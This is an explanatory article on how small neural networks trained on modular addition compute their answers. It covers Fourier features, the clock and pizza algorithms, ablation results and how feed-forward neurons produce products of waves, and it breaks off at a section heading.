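# How feed-forward layers multiply in networks trained on modular arithmetic

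## What is the task, and why can no purely linear network solve it?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p, called the modulus. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, the answer is (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Hours on a clock add this way, with p = 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. It ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves the remainder 1.

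Modular arithmetic doesn't require a neural network, but researchers train small ones on it because they can be taken apart weight by weight and because the method they learn is strange. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that it used trigonometry. The network turned each number into a handful of waves, multiplied the waves of a with the waves of b, and read the answer off the result. The multiplication is surprising because most of what a neural network does is weighted addition, and the feed-forward layer, which holds many of the weights, has no built-in operation for multiplying one input by another.

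The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare networks trained on modular addition to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, because the networks are easy to train by the thousand and small enough to map connection by connection. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still treats modular arithmetic as an important test case for how networks arrive at structured algorithms.

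### What the network receives and returns

The network receives the number 10 as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a single 1 in the position that stands for 10. These vectors only label the numbers, so nothing in the input marks 4 as lying between 3 and 5. The network must learn from training any order or circularity it uses.

The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and its prediction is the candidate with the highest logit. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, define the margin on a pair (a, b) as the logit of the correct answer minus the largest of the other logits, so the network is right exactly when the margin is positive. There are only p² pairs, or 12,769 for p = 113, the modulus that Nanda and colleagues used. Experimenters train the network on some of the pairs and test it on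 the rest. Networks often fit the training pairs early but begin to answer the unseen pairs correctly only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design behind current language models. It reads three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. It has these parts:

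- The **embedding** is a matrix with one column for each number. Multiplying it by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding works as a lookup table that replaces each label with a list of (here) 128 numbers.
- **Attention** carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each of its units, the heads, computes a weight for every position, multiplies what it reads at each position by that weight, and adds up the results.
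- The **feed-forward layer**, or MLP, applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, then a second linear map. A coordinate in the middle is a neuron, and its value before the nonlinear function is its pre-activation. The function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.
- A **skip connection** runs around attention and another around the feed-forward layer. Each adds the layer's input to its output, so that a layer amends a running total and does not overwrite it.

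The final linear map, the unembedding, turns the running total into logits. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models apply between layers. This matters for what follows because the rescaling is nonlinear.

Simpler networks also learn the task. Pearce and colleagues trained a network for p = 67 that looks up one column for a and one for b, adds the columns, applies ReLU in 24 neurons and multiplies by an output matrix. Zhong and colleagues kept the transformer but froze its attention weights at constant values, which in effect leaves a feed-forward network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares four variants: constant attention, learned attention, and two networks without attention, one that adds the two embeddings and one that concatenates them.

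### Numbers as waves

Each number a from 0 to p − 1 can be placed on a circle at the angle ω_k·a, where ω_k = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face, with each hour 30 degrees after the last. With k = 5, each step covers 150 degrees, so 0, 1 and 2 sit at 0, 150 and 300 degrees, and the twelve numbers fill the same twelve places in a different order. The point for a has coordinates cos(ω_k·a) and sin(ω_k·a). As a runs from 0 to p − 1, each coordinate traces a wave with k full cycles.

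Any function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a constant plus a sum of such waves. Its Fourier component at frequency k is the part made up of the cosine and sine of that frequency. Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so for p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies.

Cosine is a nonlinear function, but the network needs no nonlinear layer to get cos(ω_k·a) from the input a, because the embedding is a lookup table and the column for a can hold that value like any other. Waves also account for the remainder. Going p steps round the circle leads back to the starting point, so the angles ω_k·(a + b) and ω_k·((a + b) mod p) point in the same direction.

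Getting from that angle to an answer is easy too. Give each candidate c the score

cos(ω_k(a + b − c)) = cos(ω_k(a + b))·cos(ω_k·c) + sin(ω_k(a + b))·sin(ω_k·c).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For a given c, cos(ω_k·c) and sin(ω_k·c) are fixed numbers that can be stored as weights, so a linear map can compute the score once cos(ω_k(a + b)) and sin(ω_k(a + b)) are available. With a single frequency, some wrong candidates score almost as high as the correct answer. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113 and k = 14, a candidate that misses by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the correct answer. Trained networks use several frequencies together.

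All the difficulty therefore lies between the two ends. The embedding supplies waves in a and waves in b, and the last linear map needs waves in a + b. Three identities from school trigonometry describe the ground between them. The first is the pair of angle-sum formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

We can check both formulas with the meeting that starts at 10. On the clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first formula gives 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1. So four products, followed by one subtraction and one addition, compute the modular sum.

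The second identity, product-to-sum, runs the other way:

cos α · cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

A single product of two waves contains the wanted wave in a + b and an equally large, irrelevant wave in a − b. Any mechanism that multiplies waves must remove the a − b wave, and the angle-sum formula does this by subtracting the product of the sines.

The third identity, sum-to-product, concerns what happens when a network merely adds:

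cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α + β)/2) · cos((α − β)/2)

A similar rule holds for sines, with sin((α + β)/2) replacing the first cosine on the right. Adding two embeddings therefore already produces a term that depends on half the sum of the angles, multiplied by a factor that depends on their difference.

### Why adding is not enough

A linear network that gives each answer a single score can't read the sum from the midpoint of the two inputs, although the third identity seems to suggest it could. On a clock face, 12 and 1 add up to 1 (12 counts as 0), and their midpoint lies in the direction of half past twelve. But 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of half past six, exactly opposite and equally far from the centre. Whatever a linear read-out of the midpoint adds to the score of the answer 1 for the first pair, it subtracts for the second. Pearce and colleagues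 built a fully linear model on such a circle and could make it work only by giving every answer two separate outputs, on opposite sides. They found that adding the two outputs to get one score would make the contributions cancel.

A cleverer embedding does not help, and the proof is short. Suppose every operation in the network is linear. However many layers there are, they collapse into one matrix, and a matrix applied to two one-hot vectors picks out a column for a and a column for b and adds them. The logit of the candidate c is then

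L_a[c] + M_b[c],

where L_a is a list of p scores that depends only on a, and M_b a list that depends only on b. (Constant terms can go into either list.)

We can add up the logit of the correct answer, c = a + b, over all p² pairs, with sums of a and b taken mod p. For fixed a, as b runs through its p values, a + b takes every value from 0 to p − 1 exactly once, so the terms L_a[a + b] add up to the total of the list L_a. Likewise, for fixed b, the terms M_b[a + b] add up to the total of the list M_b. The total over all pairs is therefore the sum of all entries in all the lists.

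The wrong answer c = a + b + 1 also takes every value exactly once as b runs through its values with a fixed, and as a does with b fixed, so its grand total is the same sum of all entries. If the correct answer had the higher logit on every pair, its grand total would be higher. The totals are equal, so on at least one pair the wrong answer's logit is at least as high as the correct answer's.

The smallest case is p = 2, where modular addition is the exclusive-or of two bits, the textbook example of a function that no linear classifier can compute. Summed over the four input pairs, the scores for the correct answers and the wrong answers contain the same eight terms from the lists, so the correct answer can't score higher on every pair.

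The argument holds regardless of how the network was trained, how wide it is or whether it uses waves. It also applies to a + b + 2 and any other answer that is off by a fixed amount, so the correct answer's average lead over each of them is exactly zero.

A linear network can still do ordinary addition, but it can't also handle sums that wrap round. Let the score of each possible answer c be 2c(a + b) − c², which splits into a part for a and a part for b. For 3 + 4 the score is 14c − c², which peaks at the correct answer, 7. For 10 + 3 it is 26c − c², which is still rising at 11, the last number on the clock, so the network answers 11 instead of 1. This rule gets 78 of the 144 pairs right, which are all the pairs whose sum is below 12.

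Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure how closely a network's neurons track the sum a + b, and their measurement shows the same obstacle. They average each neuron's value over all pairs with the same sum, then calculate how much of its variation remains. If a neuron's value is a function of a plus a function of b, none remains, because a and b each take every value once within each group of pairs, so every group has the same average. Additive neurons can therefore carry a great deal of information about a and about b without having any component that depends on the sum alone.

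### Where the multiplication can happen

Some step has to combine a and b in a way that no sum of separate contributions from each can reproduce. The angle-sum formulas show that products of waves would work, but the task involves multiplication even without waves. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes the target using one-hot vectors. If x and y are the one-hot vectors for a and b, entry c of the correct output is the sum over s of x_s · y_(c−s), with the index taken mod p. Each term is the product of an entry of x and an entry of y, and only the term with s = a can be nonzero.

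A network could in principle store one such product for every pair, but that would mean memorising all p² entries of the table. It needs far fewer products if it represents the inputs as waves, because four products at a given frequency give both the cosine and the sine of the summed angle for every pair.

In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, only attention and the feed-forward layer can supply the nonlinear step, since the embedding, the skip connections and the unembedding are all linear. Attention is an obvious candidate because it multiplies the two inputs by design: the weight a head gives to a depends on how a compares with b, and the head multiplies this weight by content read from a. The feed-forward layer is a less likely multiplier, since each neuron only forms a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. But when the attention weights are frozen, as in the variant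 of Zhong and colleagues, everything before the neurons is linear, so the feed-forward layer has to supply the nonlinear step alone.

The proof also narrows down which part of a ReLU neuron can give the right answer its lead. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) splits the function into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. In a network with frozen attention, the pre-activation x is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, so the first half adds a score of the form L_a[c] + M_b[c] to the logits. That half can shift individual logits, but it cannot give the right answer any lead on average, so the lead has to come from the absolute value.

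Interpretability researchers care about this step beyond arithmetic. They can break a layer's activations (the numbers it produces for a given input) into simpler features, but they have far less developed methods for explaining how a nonlinear layer turns the features it receives into the features it passes on. Yip and colleagues called this an open problem in 2024, and they illustrated it with the same fact as the proof above. A chain of linear layers, each an m × m matrix, is equivalent to a single matrix with m² entries, however long the chain. With a ReLU between the layers, they can no longer be combined this way, so a full description may need every entry of every matrix.

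Yip and colleagues argue that the feed-forward layer had remained a black box even in modular addition. Earlier work had identified the waves on either side of the layer and confirmed the match by running the network on every possible pair. They say such a check doesn't explain how the layer works inside, because it compresses nothing. That standard is severe, and a description of a layer's inputs and outputs is useful even if it falls short. But exhaustive checking is possible only because the task is so small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols instead of 113 numbers, there would be 2.5 billion pairs.

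## What goes into the feed-forward layer of these networks, and what comes out?

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer for p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through that set, its output was also correct for nearly all the remaining pairs. They ran the trained network on every pair and took Fourier transforms of its weights and activations, which express each table of numbers as a sum of waves.

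On the input side, only six of the 56 possible frequencies have any appreciable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. The particular numbers seem to be an accident of training, since four more runs with different random seeds each ended up with a different set of three or four.

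### Reading the layer from its output

The outputs of the 512 ReLU neurons pass through two linear maps, the second half of the feed-forward layer and the unembedding, to produce the logits. Because there is nothing nonlinear between them, the two maps multiply into a single matrix, the neuron-logit map. Each of its 512 columns holds the amounts by which one neuron raises or lowers the scores of the 113 candidate answers.

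Working with this matrix alone ignores the skip connection, which carries the layer's input past the neurons. When Nanda and colleagues set that connection to zero, accuracy did not change, and the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. (The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over pairs. A network that gave all 113 answers the same score would have a loss of 4.73.) So almost everything that matters for the answer passes through the neurons.

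Ten waves in c, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, combine to reproduce the columns of the neuron-logit map with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each wave has a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, which researchers call a direction in neuron space. Multiplying each neuron's value by its number in the list and adding the results determines how much of that wave goes into the logits.

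If the network scores candidates with cos(ω_k(a + b − c)), the reading that goes with cos(ω_k·c) has to be cos(ω_k(a + b)), and the reading that goes with sin(ω_k·c) has to be sin(ω_k(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues computed the readings on all pairs. For the cosine at k = 14 the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(ω₁₄a)·cos(ω₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(ω₁₄a)·sin(ω₁₄b).

This is the angle-sum formula with slightly unequal coefficients. The product-to-sum identity turns it into the sum of a wave in a + b of height 44.1 and a wave in a − b of height 0.5. By this point the network has removed nearly all of the unwanted a − b wave, which is at most 4% as tall as the a + b wave in all ten readings.

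A single wave in a + b accounts for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in each of the ten readings. In the four extra runs, the range is 92.7% to 99.3%. The logits follow the same pattern. There is one logit for every combination of a, b and c, about 1.4 million in all, and a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(ω_k(a + b − c)) accounts for 95% of their variation.

Other set-ups gave less tidy results. Across five two-layer transformers, the average figure for the readings ranged from 72% to 95%. In networks trained with light dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the figure was 65% to 71%, and the embeddings were no longer limited to a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues still conclude that all the networks they trained with weight decay (a steady pressure towards small weights) that generalised used some version of the same algorithm.

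Most of the feed-forward neurons fall into groups, each tied to one frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a degree-2 polynomial in the waves of a single frequency, cos(ω_k·a), sin(ω_k·a), cos(ω_k·b) and sin(ω_k·b). Such a polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the waves and the products of two waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency was enough to reproduce over 85% of the variation in the output. A neuron's outgoing weights match its frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the k = 14 group affect the logits almost only through cos(ω₁₄·c) and sin(ω₁₄·c).

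The fit behind the figure of 433 shows that each of these neurons deals with one frequency and does nothing much more complicated than multiplying two waves. It does not show that the neurons multiply, because a weighted sum of waves with no products is also a polynomial of degree at most 2, so a neuron that only added its inputs would pass the test. The evidence for products comes from the readings.

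### What the ablations establish

Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the layer's output and measured the loss again, because a good fit doesn't guarantee that the network depends on the part that fits.

| Change to the neurons' values | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced by their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the terms in a + b kept | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten directions kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
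| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Replacing 433 neurons with the polynomials raised the loss by 3%, so whatever the polynomials miss in those neurons has little effect on the network's performance. They must miss something, because ReLU cuts a wave off flat at zero, and a polynomial of this kind has no flat stretches. The test doesn't cover the other 79 neurons, which kept their original values. It also doesn't show how the neurons' weights produce the polynomials, because Nanda and colleagues fitted them to the neurons' outputs rather than deriving them from the weights.

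Keeping only the terms in cos(ω_k(a + b)) and sin(ω_k(a + b)) lowered the loss by 77%, because the discarded terms were noise. Waves in a alone or in b alone can't raise the correct answer's score above the others on average, and neither can waves in a − b, because for any given difference every sum is equally common. The test is strong evidence that the network needs only the waves in a + b from the layer. It doesn't show how the layer makes them, since the ReLU neurons ran as usual and the experimenters filtered their outputs afterwards, using a Fourier transform over all the pairs.

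The network also needs the ten directions. Removing them raises its loss above that of a network that assigns every answer the same probability.

The percentages also need care because they compare tiny numbers. One wrong answer among the 12,769 pairs would push the average loss above 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the networks in the first four rows answer every pair correctly. The 3% and the 77% describe how confident the network is, not how many mistakes it makes.

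### Two attention heads already multiply

None of these tests shows that the neurons did all the multiplying, because some of the products found in the layer's output could already have been in its input. Nanda and colleagues show in an appendix that some were, for two of the five frequencies.

Attention in this network has a simple form. The heads give the equals sign itself almost no weight (0.1 to 0.4% on average), so in each head the weights on a and b add up to 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to

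½ + g(a) − g(b),

where g is a wave of a single frequency. The formula reproduces 98 to 99% of the variation in each of the four heads. If v(a) is the content that the head reads from a, and v(b) the content it reads from b, its output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))·(v(a) − v(b)).

Multiplying out the last term gives −g(a)·v(b) − g(b)·v(a), plus terms that depend only on a or only on b. When v contains waves of the same frequency as g, the first two terms supply the products of waves required by the angle-sum formulas. This happens in two of the heads, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52.

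The remaining two heads each produce product terms, but these cancel when the network adds the heads' outputs, leaving v(a) + v(b). They cancel because both heads have a g of frequency 42, with opposite signs, and read nearly identical content, which includes all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

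What the neurons have to do therefore depends on the frequency. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, they receive sums of waves and have to form every product themselves. At 35 and 52, attention does some of the multiplication, but the formula above implies that it can't finish. Suppose g is a cosine with some shift. If v is the sine with the same shift, the cross terms add up to a pure wave in a + b. If v is the cosine, they add up to a wave in a + b and an equally large wave in a − b, and no linear map can separate the two. The layer's output contains both the sine and the cosine of ω_k(a + b) with hardly any a − b wave, so the neurons must remove the a − b wave even at the frequencies where attention has already done some of the multiplication.

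The experiments don't measure the shares more precisely than this. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3, but the heads also carry a and b to the equals sign, so zeroing them removes the network's inputs along with any products.

The 2023 paper attributes the multiplication to both attention and the feed-forward layer, but later summaries mention only one of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as attributing the multiplication to attention, while Yip and colleagues' summary attributes it to the feed-forward layer.

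### The clock and the pizza

If attention can multiply, one way to learn what the neurons do alone is to hold the attention weights constant. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo p = 59, each with 512 ReLU neurons and 80% of the pairs as training data. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but they appeared to compute the sum differently.

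The method they attribute to the network with ordinary attention is the one that Nanda and colleagues had described, and they call it the clock:

1. Place a and b on a circle, at the angles ω_k·a and ω_k·b.
2. Multiply their coordinates according to the angle-sum formulas, which gives the point at the angle ω_k(a + b).
3. Give each candidate c the score cos(ω_k(a + b − c)).

With constant attention they found a different procedure, the pizza:

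1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. By the sum-to-product identity, the midpoint is cos(ω_k(a − b)/2) times the point at the angle ω_k(a + b)/2.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint. The result is |cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)| times the point at the angle ω_k(a + b).
4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)|·cos(ω_k(a + b − c)).

The pizza gets its name from the midpoints, which lie inside the circle like toppings, whereas the clock's points stay on the rim. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices. The linear network could not handle opposite midpoints, but doubling their angles makes them point in the same direction. For example, the midpoints of 12 + 1 and 6 + 7 lie at 15 and 195 degrees, which double to 30 and 390 degrees, and 390 degrees is the same angle as 30.

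The pizza needs no multiplication of a by b, only a way to double an angle, and Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values come close to doing this. For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error that never exceeds 0.17. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values in pairs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the sine of the doubled angle, the same rule works with the axes turned by 45 degrees.

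We can try the rule on the meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. The points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15 degrees. The rule gives 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183 for the cosine part and, with turned axes, 0.095 for the sine part. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at 27 degrees. The nearest hour is 1, at 30 degrees, which is the right answer. But the point is only 0.21 from the centre, whereas the clock would put it at a distance of 1.

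### Why some pairs are hard for the pizza

The distance is short because of the factor |cos(ω_k(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. The factor is 1 when a and b are at the same point and falls to 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums (8, 10 and 0 mod 12), but their midpoints are all at the centre, so the pairs can't be told apart after averaging.

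No choice of weights avoids this at a single frequency. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of waves of one frequency that is symmetric in a and b equals cos(ω_k(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. This cosine is zero for an opposite pair, so a neuron whose input is such a sum receives only its constant bias and has no angle to double.

When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the factor can be as small as 0.027, so the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the others. Using several frequencies solves this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. The constant-attention network had its main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so when one circle fails on a pair, the other two can still determine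 the answer. With only one circle left in its embedding, the network got 32.8% of the pairs right.

Zhong and colleagues noticed a second remedy, which they call accompanying pizzas. For each main circle the embedding also had one of twice the frequency, on which formerly opposite points fall together. The midpoint on this companion circle contributes

−cos(ω_k(a − b))·cos(ω_k(a + b − c))

to the score of c. No neurons are necessary for this, because the expression splits into a part that depends on a and c and a part that depends on b and c. It therefore can't favour the correct answer on average, and it doesn't: it raises the correct score for pairs more than a quarter-turn apart and lowers it for closer pairs. It shifts some of the lead from pairs that have plenty to pairs that have almost none. In the finished network the companions mattered little. Without them accuracy fell from 100%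 to 99.7%, and on their own they reached 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early in training to cover the weakness of the main circles and that weight decay then makes them fade.

### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms give the right answers, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues designed tests that tell them apart, using the factor and how the two inputs enter the calculation.

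Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses are the same in the pizza algorithm, because the logit depends only on the average of the two embeddings. They generally differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies values from a by values from b, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the responses, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c, was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

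Highly symmetric gradients rule out the clock algorithm but are only weak evidence for the pizza algorithm. A network with constant attention adds the two embeddings before any neuron acts on them, so almost any method it might learn would have symmetric gradients. Zhong and colleagues therefore use gradient symmetry to exclude the clock and a different measure to identify the pizza.

That measure, distance irrelevance, is computed from the logit of the correct answer. This logit is the same for all pairs (a, b) in the clock formula, but depends on how far apart a and b are in the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues group the pairs by their difference a − b, average the spread of the correct logit within the groups, and divide that average by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost entirely determines the correct logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17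 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and higher values as typical of the clock.

For the most direct comparison, they reduced the embedding to two of its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), which left just one circle, and ran the network with everything else unchanged. The constant-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. They also compared the formulas with all 205,379 logits of the constant-attention network. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula reproduced about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula's figure is this high because the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1.

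This evidence applies to one circle at a time. Yip and colleagues studied a whole constant-attention network, which should use the pizza method, and found that the clock formula matched its logits better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (R² measures fit, and 1 is perfect). When they counted only what the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes, the order reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. They attribute the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which helps with the same nearly opposite pairs as the companion circles do. Isolating a single circle removes that wave, which would explain why Zhong and colleagues saw such a close match to the pizza formula. A network can therefore double angles inside its neurons and still produce logits that fit the clock formula better.

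### How the attention setting shifts the algorithm

Between constant and ordinary attention there is a continuous range, and Zhong and colleagues trained networks across it. Their attention rate is the share of ordinary attention in a blend of the two: at 0 the weights are constant, and at 1 attention works normally. (McCracken and colleagues use the scale in the same direction, but Yip and colleagues describe it the other way round.)

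Most of the networks with circular embeddings were pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks, meaning those with longer embedding vectors, needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between linear layers and attention. Widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, but an attention head still applies only one weight per position.

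If that is right, a wide enough network should learn the pizza method even with ordinary attention. They tried this at a width of 1,024, eight times their usual width, and after several attempts obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which make it a pizza by both measures. So a network that has attention does not necessarily use it to multiply. A network can also move from one method to the other during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

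Some networks may also use clocks on some circles and pizzas on others. The p = 113 network of Nanda and colleagues is a candidate, since at three of its five frequencies the neurons receive only sums of waves, as they do in the pizza. The clock formula's close fit to the network's logits seems to be evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, given the finding of Yip and colleagues.

The comparison between these two algorithms includes only networks whose embeddings are almost perfect circles. Of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, 34% of those with one layer met that standard, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and the paper does not explain most of them. Researchers also disagree about whether the circular networks use two distinct algorithms. *On the geometry and topology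 of representations* argues that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm with equivalent representations, and McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two versions of one more abstract method.

### What the recordings leave out

Yip and colleagues object that a record of the layer's outputs doesn't explain how the neurons produce them. This objection applies to both 2023 studies, and Yip and colleagues make it precise by counting operations. Checking the layer on every input takes a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs times the size of a weight matrix, which for the p = 113 network is 12,769 × 512 × 128, or about 840 million. Someone who understood how the weights produce the outputs should be able to read through the weights once and bound the error for all inputs together, which would take on the order of 80,000 steps.

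The criticism applies more to Nanda and colleagues than to Zhong and colleagues, who did propose a mechanism, the rule |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. But that rule describes an idealised circuit with two absolute values for each output, and the circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated. In one network they examined in detail, a variant without attention, 44 neurons served a single circle. Zhong and colleagues printed the incoming and outgoing weights of all 44, added up the neurons' contributions for each angle t and plotted the total. It was very nearly 8 cos(2t + 2), a shifted wave with double the frequency.

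The plot confirms that the angle doubles, but it doesn't show why 44 irregular-looking sets of weights add up to a doubled wave. Yip and colleagues, and later *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), have since found an answer, which is that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. A phase here is the shift of a wave in the neuron's weights.

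## How can neurons that only add their inputs produce a product?

Before its nonlinear function acts, a neuron holds only a sum: a reading u of the number a plus a reading v of the number b. Squaring the sum is enough to produce a product:

(u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v²

The term 2uv combines a and b in a way that addition cannot. Squaring also produces the terms u² and v². Most of the networks described so far use ReLU instead of squaring. Theorists start from squaring because the algebra is exact, and because weights that a network learned with ReLU also work when squaring replaces ReLU.

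If the readings are cos(ω_k·a) and cos(ω_k·b), the squared sum is

1 + ½cos(2ω_k·a) + ½cos(2ω_k·b) + cos(ω_k(a + b)) + cos(ω_k(a − b)).

The network needs the wave in a + b and has to get rid of the other four terms.

A feed-forward layer could isolate the product by subtracting one square from another. A neuron that squares u + v produces u² + 2uv + v², and one that squares u − v produces u² − 2uv + v², so the difference is exactly 4uv. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) builds the whole step from such pairs, with eight squaring neurons per frequency. Four square the sums and differences of the two cosines and of the two sines, and together they give cos(ω_k(a + b)). The other four square the sums and differences of a cosine and a sine, and give sin(ω_k(a + b)). The weights that combine the squares are all ¼, −¼ or 0. With perfect precision, a single frequency is enough to rank the correct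 answer first when p is prime, so eight squaring neurons could add modulo any prime.

Researchers who study trained networks report that each neuron's output contains unwanted terms, which cancel only when the network adds the outputs of many neurons.

### Gromov's construction

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives a formula for every weight in a squaring network that works by this kind of cancellation. The network has no biases, and its neurons have separate incoming weights for a and for b. Each neuron has one frequency k, an input phase φ_a for the first number and an input phase φ_b for the second:

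- its incoming weight from a is cos(ω_k·a + φ_a);
- its incoming weight from b is cos(ω_k·b + φ_b);
- its outgoing weight to the candidate c is cos(ω_k·c + ψ), with ψ = φ_a + φ_b.

Gromov picks each neuron's two input phases independently and uniformly at random from the full circle, and uses a rule to set only the output phase.

To see what the rule achieves, we can square the neuron's pre-activation and multiply by its outgoing weight. The product-to-sum identity then splits the neuron's contribution to the logit of c into nine waves:

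| Angle of the wave | Height | Remaining phase |
|---|---|---|
| ω_k(a + b − c) | ½ | none |
| ω_k(a + b + c) | ½ | 2φ_a + 2φ_b |
| ω_k(a − b − c) | ½ | −2φ_b |
| ω_k(a − b + c) | ½ | 2φ_a |
| ω_k(2a − c) | ¼ | φ_a − φ_b |
| ω_k(2b − c) | ¼ | φ_b − φ_a |
| ω_k(2a + c) | ¼ | 3φ_a + φ_b |
| ω_k(2b + c) | ¼ | φ_a + 3φ_b |
| ω_k·c | 1 | φ_a + φ_b |

Only the wave in a + b − c, the one needed for the answer, has the same phase in every neuron. At the correct answer it equals ½ in each neuron, so it adds up to N/2 over N neurons. The phase of each other wave varies randomly between neurons, so the wave is positive in some and negative in others, and its total grows only like the square root of N. A wide enough network therefore ranks the correct answer first. Unlike the exact subtraction above, the result is approximate at any finite width.

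Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how the construction's accuracy depends on its width. For p = 97, averaged over 40 random draws of the phases, it got 61.5% of the pairs right with 32 squaring neurons, 95.6% with 64 and 99.97% with 128. There are 48 frequencies for p = 97, so 64 neurons average fewer than two per frequency, and much of the cancellation must therefore happen between neurons of different frequencies.

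The same weights also work with ReLU, but the network needs more neurons. Gromov observed this but could not prove it, and Swaroop later proved that the ReLU version approaches perfect accuracy as the width grows. Swaroop also calculated that, with random phases, a ReLU neuron adds 0.135 on average to the correct logit, with a standard deviation of 0.48, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.28. For a squaring neuron, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.03, a ratio of 0.49. The ratio for the whole network grows with the square root of the width, so ReLU should need about three times as many neurons. Swaroop's accuracies fit this well. With 96 ReLU neurons the network reached 58.5%, close to the figure for 32 squaring neurons, and with 192 it reached 92.2%, close to the figure for 64.

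### Trained networks follow the phase rule

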